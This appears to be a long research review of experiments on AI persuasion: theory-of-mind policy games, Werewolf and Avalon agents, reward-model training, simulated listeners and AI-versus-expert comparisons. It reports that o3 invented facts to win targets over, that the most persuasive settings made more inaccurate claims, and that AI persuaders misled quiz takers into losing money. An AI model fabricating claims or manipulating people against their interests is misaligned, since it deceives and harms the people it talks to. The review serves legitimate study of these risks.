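Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested the further step with a game. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three policies. Each policy raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as ocean energy production, marine life and the income of coastal towns. The persuader sees all nine effects, and the target sees five.

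The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. A policy gains a point for each effect the target likes and loses a point for each effect the target dislikes. Unknown effects count as zero. In this invented round, the target likes energy and marine life and is indifferent to income, so income never affects the score.

| Policy | Energy | Marine life | Score at the start | After two facts | With every fact |
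|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | Rises (unknown to target) | No change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Rises (unknown to target) | Rises (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Rises | Falls (unknown to target) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A produces more energy and that C harms marine life. Revealing only the first fact leaves A and C tied, which may not be enough, and revealing everything makes the target prefer B. If the target had disliked energy production, the fact about A would have counted against A.

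Moore and colleagues built every round on this pattern. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, this is hidden and the persuader has to ask.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

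(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact, and the bracketed term is the chance that, in that case, both necessary facts have come up. The product peaks at 7.5 per cent when n is 6.

### A target that ignores rhetoric

In the first experiment, the target was a program. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked what it knew or valued, but offered no information unasked. It changed its choice only when new facts changed the scores, and kept its earlier choice in a tie. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since superseded. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) first reported the human results, which come from 401 games played by 124 people. The table also includes two later experiments with human targets.

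| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of human persuaders | Success of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 54% | 94% |

When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it won against the program about three times as often as people did, but when these were hidden, it did no better than guessing. In the hidden games, people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one published game, o3 spent its first three messages praising a policy because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. The target disliked both, which o3 found out only after its fourth message.

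People were not good at the game either. Some never won, a few won every time, and seeing the target's values did not help. Moore and colleagues suspect that many players had trouble with the instructions.

The researchers conclude that o3 shows no evidence that it can plan around another mind. They suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 relies on learned associations. Their 2025 tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, suggest a narrower fault. It won about 20 per cent of hidden games under the normal instructions, 60 per cent after seeing one example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when the format forced it to choose on each turn between asking and revealing. The two higher figures come from only 20 games each, and a simple hint to ask questions did not help. Still, the 80 per cent result shows that o1-preview can use answers about a hidden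 mind. Much of what it lacked was the habit of seeking those answers, and training might supply that more easily than a missing concept of other minds.

### People as targets

The second experiment used people as targets instead of the program. Each target received a set of values to act on and earned $1 for making the best choice, and human persuaders earned $1 per success. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The researchers did not tell anyone during play whether their partner was a person or o3.

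o3 now came out ahead of human persuaders in all four comparisons, though only its leads in the games with visible values were statistically significant. It had gone from no better than guessing against the program to winning about half its hidden games against people.

These results come from fewer than half of the games played. Across the two experiments, Moore and colleagues excluded 99 unfinished games and another 406 in which the target's first choice, made before any conversation, did not fit the target's values. In the third experiment, they excluded 75 per cent of o3's completed games and 49 per cent of the human persuaders' for the second reason. The 94 per cent in the table is 17 of 18 games.

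Targets made their first choice before the persuaders spoke, so the persuaders could not have caused the mismatches, but excluding those games may have left unusually careful targets. With the 406 games restored, o3 kept its lead where values were visible. In the third experiment, its lead where values were hidden also became significant, although some restored targets may have favoured the persuader's policy from the start. o3's gain from seeing people's values was no longer significant. The evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as these amateurs is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it benefits from knowing their values.

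Giving in also seems to have cost the targets money in the second experiment. The persuader's preferred policy was never the best one for the target, and targets earned an average bonus of $0.09, compared with $0.55 for persuaders. This comes closer than most experiments to talking people into acting against their own interests, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI can do. But the targets did not knowingly give anything up, because persuaders could withhold the facts that would have warned them.

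### How o3 won without asking

Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it would have made the choice the persuader wanted only 2 per cent of the time, whether the persuader was human or o3. Almost none of the persuaders' success with people therefore came from revealing exactly the right facts.

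Part of the explanation is that people are more obliging than the program. When two policies looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, but a person could switch as a favour without apparently losing anything. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game in the second experiment. When one target said ocean health mattered most, o3 rebuilt its case around reefs.

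o3 also argued in ways that the program would have ignored. It tried to change what people cared about, and it made things up. The game specified only whether a policy would raise or lower something, but o3 told targets about turbines that turned at under five revolutions a minute and a 2 per cent royalty for local towns. A persuader who kept to the known facts could not have answered such questions so fully. Some of o3's success may also reflect claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation, although revealing more of the nine official facts did not clearly predict success.

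### Lying and detecting lies in Werewolf

The targets in Moore's game had no reason to mislead anyone, but in hidden-role games some players have to. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who eliminate one villager each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. A wolf has to keep track of what an innocent player would know and talk as if they knew only that.

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament among seven language models, with ten matches for each pair. GPT-5 won 96.7 per cent of its games, according to The Decoder. Other models made mistakes that exposed their roles. Kimi-K2, playing a wolf, analysed aloud why the wolves had attacked Alice, who pointed out that only the wolves and the Witch, a villager with special powers, could know about the attack. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro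 and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on a separate leaderboard (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

In both contests, the models played only against other models, which can be easy to fool. In one of Foaster's games, a player with the power to check identities correctly named a wolf on the first day. The wolf called the accusation divisive, and the village voted out the accuser.

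There is less evidence from games with people. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to support its guesses about other players with evidence from the game. The training penalised it for citing a remark if deleting that remark left its conclusion unchanged. Sixteen volunteers then played five games each, with four AI agents in every game. The new agent won 46.8 per cent of its games and the humans 45.2 per cent, a negligible difference in such a small test. People hardly ever voted against the agent. Yet in games between models, it identified only 32.6 per cent of other players' roles correctly. Guessing at the start of such a game that everyone else is an ordinary villager would be right about 40 per cent of the time. The agent seems to have been better at avoiding suspicion than at identifying other players' roles.

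A stronger test against people used Avalon, a similar game in which two evil players try to sabotage a team's quests. Avalon often requires logical deduction. Suppose there are five players, and a quest by Alice and Bob fails, as does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is innocent. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the deduction to a separate program that calculates how likely each player is to be evil. The language model only interprets the chat and writes messages.

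Three copies of this agent and one human teammate won 10 of 15 games against two human opponents, who were novices and did not know that machines were playing. Teams with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of the agent won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the agent played only the honest side. The result suggests that an explicit model of other players helps when they are lying, and that this model can be a set of probabilities. This agent estimated those probabilities with a neural network trained on old games.

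### Context missing from the data

Deming argued in 2017 that social skill rests on tacit knowledge, and a more specific version of that argument appeared in 2026. To infer someone's goals from their behaviour, an observer has to know what that person believed at the time, including any false beliefs, and often no dataset contains this. A colleague who turns down a promotion may dislike the work, or may mistakenly think that the new manager dislikes them. People can learn such things from a few encounters. What they learn about one person transfers poorly to the next, so a machine that learns slowly cannot compensate by reusing what it learns across millions of users.

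Some experiments support this. Language models predicted the choices of greedy or cautious players slightly better than people did, but did much worse with players who reversed the usual patterns. Unlike the models, people improved as they watched more rounds. People also expected a player who was greedy in one game to be greedy in the next. The models failed to make this connection even though the instructions said such habits carried over.

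These experiments used models older than GPT-5, which has since done better on a related test. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 did about as well as people. In rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than people by adjusting to opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 can evidently learn about a particular opponent during a game, though these opponents were all programs and the games involved no conversation.

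Good play in the same study doesn't prove that a model can predict the other player's moves. Telling three older models to predict the employer's move before choosing raised all their scores, even though one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicted worse than chance.

The argument that machines lack context is strongest for long relationships, where much of what matters was never written down. It is weaker where a machine can read years of someone's messages, because it would then know more about them than a new colleague does. A machine can also ask for the context it lacks, although o3 mostly failed to do so.

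### Does persuasion require a model of the listener?

In a short conversation with a cooperative stranger, an AI apparently loses little by being unable to draw out what the other person is thinking, because people seem to seldom do this themselves. The best evidence comes from the human persuaders. They had shown against the program that they could draw out a target's hidden thoughts, but with human targets they asked fewer than two questions per hidden game, and their conversations would almost never have persuaded the program.

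Reading the other player's mind matters more when that player has something to hide, like a supplier who is short of cash or a wolf among villagers in the game Werewolf. Moore and colleagues also expect people to do better than o3 at persuading listeners who weigh each argument carefully, but they have not tested this. Even with guarded opponents, an AI can model what the other player is thinking without anything like human intuition. The Avalon agent and Cicero both did it by calculation, though they played games with fixed rules and had thousands of recorded games to work from.

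## Training language models to persuade

A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. To improve a persuader in the same way, a developer would need to know after each change whether it had become more persuasive. Researchers usually measure this by the persuasive effect, the difference in average attitude, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who met the persuader and a control group who did not. Small changes in this effect are hard to detect because people's attitudes differ so much to begin with.

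### The cost of comparing two persuaders

Suppose one version of a chatbot is really one point more persuasive than another, and attitudes to the topic vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. To tell the two versions apart, each needs a group of n people, where

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation and δ (delta) is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Each group therefore needs 2 × 2.8² × 25², or 9,800, people.

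AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). At that rate, about 1,360 games a second, it would have finished 19,600 games, one for each person in the two groups, in under 15 seconds. The same number of nine-minute conversations takes 2,940 hours of people's time. At £12 an hour, a common rate for online research, the developer would spend about £35,000 just to learn which of two versions is better.

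Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by asking participants for their opinion before they talk to the chatbot. Much of the variation in attitudes already exists at that point, and the earlier answers let researchers remove it. If opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², which reduces it from 9,800 to about 3,500. Larger differences also take fewer people to detect, with a three-point difference requiring a ninth as many as a one-point difference.

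A statistical model can also learn what successful conversations have in common by pooling thousands of noisy ones, so training doesn't require knowing for certain how well each version works.

### A model that predicts changes of mind

The largest attempt to train language models to persuade is a set of three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In total, 42,357 people in Britain took part 76,977 times. Each time, they talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

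Participants answered three questions about the position, chatted with the model for two to ten turns, and answered the same questions again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to build a reward model, which predicts how well an output will score. They cut each conversation off at every turn, so a seven-turn chat gave seven training examples of increasing length. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how far the participant's attitude would move by the end of the conversation. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether they would give the latest message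 a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it harder for the model to memorise quirks of the examples.

In the later experiments, a language model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. This process did not train the language model itself. Facebook's 2017 bargaining program chose among its drafts by simulating the rest of the conversation, whereas the reward model was trained on real people's changes of mind.

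A simple model shows what limits this method. Suppose the drafts vary in how persuasive they really are, with a standard deviation of s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ (rho) with the truth. If both follow a bell curve, picking the best-scoring of 12 drafts yields an average gain of

1.63 × ρ × s

over picking one at random. With 20 drafts, the multiplier rises only to 1.87. Writing more drafts therefore helps less than writing more varied ones or predicting people's reactions better.

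With open models, whose weights anyone can download, the reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The 2025 preprint of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts vary less, which means a smaller s in the formula.

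The team also tried a more direct method, fine-tuning the open models to imitate about 9,000 conversations in which participants had moved much further than their background and starting opinion would predict. This added a negligible 0.3 points. Noise is a likely reason, because some of these participants may have been easy to persuade whatever the chatbot said, and imitating its replies to them would teach a model little. Fine-tuning also used only the successful conversations, whereas the reward model learned from the unsuccessful ones too.

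A smaller experiment found the reverse. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 people read the texts it wrote. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made the texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments for the same claim, added only 0.03. These results are hard to compare with those from the conversations. Before either stage, the team had trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, so the fine-tuning may partly have repaired damage from that training. The team also judged which argument in each pair was more successful by how far readers' ratings had moved, which is a noisy measure.

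### What made the models more persuasive

The table compares the methods in the *Science* study. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting by up to 27 per cent.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Prompt to provide information instead of a basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 |
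| Ten times as much computation in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |

The biggest gain in persuasiveness came from a change OpenAI made to GPT-4o's post-training for its own purposes. The March 2025 version was about as large as the August 2024 version but more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which outside experts believe are much larger. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the new training was responsible.

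Model size mattered most when the team held post-training constant. Among open models the team had trained to chat in the same way, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, the estimate was 0.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, people read one message instead of holding a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more of an advantage in conversation, where they have to respond to what someone says.

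Even in conversation, persuasion rises by only a point and a half with each tenfold increase in computation. This fits the diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman expect from greater intelligence, though computation is only a rough measure of intelligence. Persuasion did not level off among the models tested, the latest of which were from early 2025. Later models are far more capable and have had different post-training, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for them.

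Personalisation had a small effect, but the experiments were large enough to measure it precisely. The models received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons and, in some versions, details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Salvi's debates with GPT-4 found a large but uncertain benefit from personal data, and had too few participants to detect an effect as small as this one. Personal data may also be less useful in a conversation because people say what they think anyway.

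The prompts covered eight approaches. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful prompt told it to provide facts and evidence, especially facts the participant was unlikely to know. Two methods with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the policy to the other person's values. Chatbots may be worse than people at these methods, so this result does not show that human canvassers should abandon them.

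### More claims, but fewer true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the number of checkable claims the models made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness that the experiments produced. Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, the prompts caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the claims caused the persuasion, because a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised.

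The team had a version of GPT-4o with web access rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of all the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The most persuasive settings did worse:

- With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.
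- The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning, which hardly affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9.

When the team combined the most effective settings, the effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 and 15.2 points for the average setting. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. In general, they made 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16 per cent, or about one, inaccurate.

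False claims do not seem to explain why these conversations were persuasive. When the team told one large Llama model to make up facts, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes probably runs out of reliable ones and resorts to unreliable ones.

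Rewarding a model for changing minds penalises a false claim only if the listener notices it, and listeners rarely do. In a later comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's impression that the persuader had made things up. A developer who wants honest persuasion therefore has to check claims separately, either during training or before the model sends them.

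Persuasion with facts can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

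That change lasted better than the changes from the political conversations, which shrank by more than half in a month. People may hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week, but few hear anything new about the moon landing that could change their minds back. It may also be easier to permanently correct a belief that rests on a specific mistake. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

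Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that such conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people think the AI is human, so the effect does not depend on a special trust in machines. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Changing opinions and getting signatures

All of these results measure persuasion by people's stated opinions. A campaign that trains a model to persuade usually wants outcomes such as votes, donations or signatures, and it would save a great deal of money if stated opinions were a good substitute for measuring these.

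*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate site, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

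After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. They also gave the organisation an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus of 50 pence to £4. These are real actions, but they required little sacrifice and do not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a test in which people act against their own interests.

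The settings that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that researchers may learn little about behaviour from studies of opinions.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they rest on few settings. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect.

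The results for the information prompt are more convincing. That prompt was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that described all the other strategies and let the model choose was the best for signatures, at 23.7 points, followed closely by one to help people plan exactly when and how they would sign. A developer who tuned a model on opinions could easily have settled on the information prompt and lost 7.5 points on signatures, the outcome that mattered to the campaign.

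Opinions also shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already did. Facts about pig farming can win over someone who is unsure, but someone who already agrees may only need a reason to sign today. A score based on changes of opinion leaves out the supporters a model persuades to sign.

A campaign can at least count signatures immediately, unlike votes. Even if it settled for measuring lasting changes of opinion, it would wait a month or more for each score, and by then most of the effect may have faded.

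### Practising on simulated people

Researchers can avoid the cost of having models practice on people by using language models to play the person being persuaded. These simulated listeners also allow a kind of measurement that is impossible with people.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each listener has a hidden character and one of four reasons to resist: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. Rules based on psychological research govern the listener's reactions. For example, it becomes permanently immune to a tactic that the persuader has repeated more than twice without progress. The settings include healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships.

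If the persuader learns only at the end whether the listener agreed, it cannot tell which of its messages helped. Liu and colleagues therefore copy the conversation after each reply and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they read off the probability the model gives to "yes" and subtract the probability it gives to "no". The average over the three questions is a belief score B between −1 and 1, and the reward for turn t is

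(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2.

The researchers delete the copy after questioning it, so the listener in the main conversation never sees the questions. A message that raises the belief score from −0.4 to 0.2 gets a reward of 0.3, while one that annoys the listener gets a negative reward. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in the score, so the persuader gains nothing by talking longer. A separate reward for the final decision, from 3 for full agreement to −3 for refusal, keeps the persuader from making the listener feel good without ever asking for anything.

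A small model trained with turn-by-turn rewards won full agreement in 63 of 120 test scenarios. The same model trained without those rewards won at most 43, and the best of five untrained models, a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, won 31. Outright refusals were rare for every system. The model trained with turn-by-turn rewards did better mainly because fewer of its conversations ended without a decision.

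This kind of training can make a model better at persuading simulated listeners. The skill also carried over to simulated listeners based on other language models, but that is weak evidence that it would work on people, because language models learn from similar text and may share the same weaknesses.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) shows how large those weaknesses can be. Jared Moore, who led the work, also designed the policy game that o3 played. In the study, GPT-5 tried to persuade people, who reported their belief after each of its messages. About half of them hardly changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reverted. The team then compared real people with several simulated listeners.

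One design keeps a listener's beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. The language model splits each persuasive message into claims and judges which beliefs each claim supports or undermines. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

Suppose a listener is considering whether social media make people stupid, and a related belief is that short videos shorten attention spans. With invented figures, the listener might put the chance that social media make people stupid at 70 per cent if the claim about videos is true and 20 per cent if it is false. If the listener gives the claim about videos a 40 per cent chance, the overall belief is

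0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

If a good study raises the 40 per cent to 60, the overall belief rises to 0.50. Repeating that social media make people stupid adds little new evidence to the network, so it should have little effect.

An ordinary language model playing the listener has no such protection. Moore and colleagues tested it with a persuader that only stated, in every message, that the proposition was true or that it was false. This moved plain simulated listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the listener's belief at about 3 on a 100-point scale, while repetition took it to 92. Of the six persuaders tested, the repetitive one was the second most successful with plain listeners, ahead of most of the leading models, but the least successful with the network listeners. A model that trained against plain listeners might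 therefore learn to repeat itself.

The evidence that the network resembles real people is mixed:

| Test | Network listener | Plain language model | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation seemed to an AI judge (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Average error in predicting a person's final beliefs and changes of belief (0–1) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |

On the first test, the network listener was indistinguishable from real people, but the judge was a language model and may have been rating how human the conversation sounded. The second test, which is closer to what a trainer needs, compared each listener's beliefs with those of a real person who had started from similar ones. The figure for real people shows how well one participant's result predicted another's. The network was barely better than the plain model on this test, and the data covered only one proposition and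 76 people. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot and leave open whether a persuader that does well with simulated listeners also does well with people.

Facebook's bargaining program lost almost all of its advantage when it moved from a simulated partner to real ones, so success in simulation may not carry over to people. The reward model in the *Science* study is also a limited kind of simulated listener, since it predicts how a person will react to a message, but it fared better. Its choices moved real people 2.3 points further with the open models. It was trained on tens of thousands of real changes of mind, whereas Liu's listeners combine a language model's learned behavior with rules that the researchers wrote. Simulation may therefore reduce the need for human practice partners, but somebody still has to collect the conversations that show how people respond.

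## AI against canvassers and champion debaters

By 2025, researchers had shown that language models could change people's opinions, but they had mostly compared the models with weak human persuaders, such as the untrained debaters in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. A model that beats such people may not be able to replace a skilled persuader. Later experiments used human persuaders with more money at stake, more practice or a career in persuasion.

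### From rough parity to a lead over paid amateurs

The first comparisons found language models and people roughly equally persuasive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Anthropic in which Claude 3 did about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 in favour of language models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. These figures are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale of 100, a difference of 0.02 is half a point.

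That average covers very different experiments, from short messages by GPT-3 about vaccination to live conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 76 per cent of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the format and the topic together, language models did better against people in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so, as they warn, its findings may largely reflect chance.

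One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid people to persuade. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

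Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude's lead was largest when it argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7 per cent against 35.4. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Accuracy was 62.4 per cent when a person misled the quiz takers and 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This study tests that prediction better than most because the misled quiz takers lost money, but its human persuaders were untrained, and the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their interests.

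Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may become wary of an AI that they have caught misleading them.

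A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall, although it was better at misleading people. The human persuaders put in little effort despite the money, writing an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The study showed that AI could beat paid amateurs, but not how it would do against a skilled persuader who had prepared.

### Four experiments with stronger opponents

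Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers and champion debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 persuadees. The team published its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the time, or a control conversation with an AI about something non-political. Persuadees earned about £12 an hour and did not know whether they were talking to a person.

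The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all since replaced by newer models. They all used a prompt to give information, which had changed opinions more than any other prompt in the team's earlier work. The two Claude models did best, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*.

The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
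|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 | Recruited online without selection | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Competed at world championships; had about 1.5 hours of practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

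The experts were well paid for an online experiment. They competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour, nearly 12 times as much as the people they tried to persuade. Experts could also choose their issues and research them in advance.

In the first two experiments, AI moved persuadees an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters achieved about two thirds of AI's effect, and the lay people about two fifths. More people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, but AI kept its lead even under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts. It also led in 45 of the 49 subgroups of persuadees examined.

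The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points. Surprisingly, AI beat them by slightly more than it beat the tournament winners, who were members of the public with a talent for the task. Years of canvassing may teach skills that help little in typed conversation, such as reading a face or keeping a stranger from walking away.

No individual human persuader did better than AI either. Human persuaders of the same kind differed little in estimated skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. This seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to a limit. If so, the limit applies only to people typing on their own, because AI was well above it.

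However, the experiments compared groups much more reliably than individuals. Each debater held about 18 conversations. If the final opinions of people who started out alike have a standard deviation of, say, 18 points, one debater's average has a standard error of 18/√18, or about 4 points. That would make it hard to tell whether a debater with a high average was unusually skilled or just lucky.

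### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

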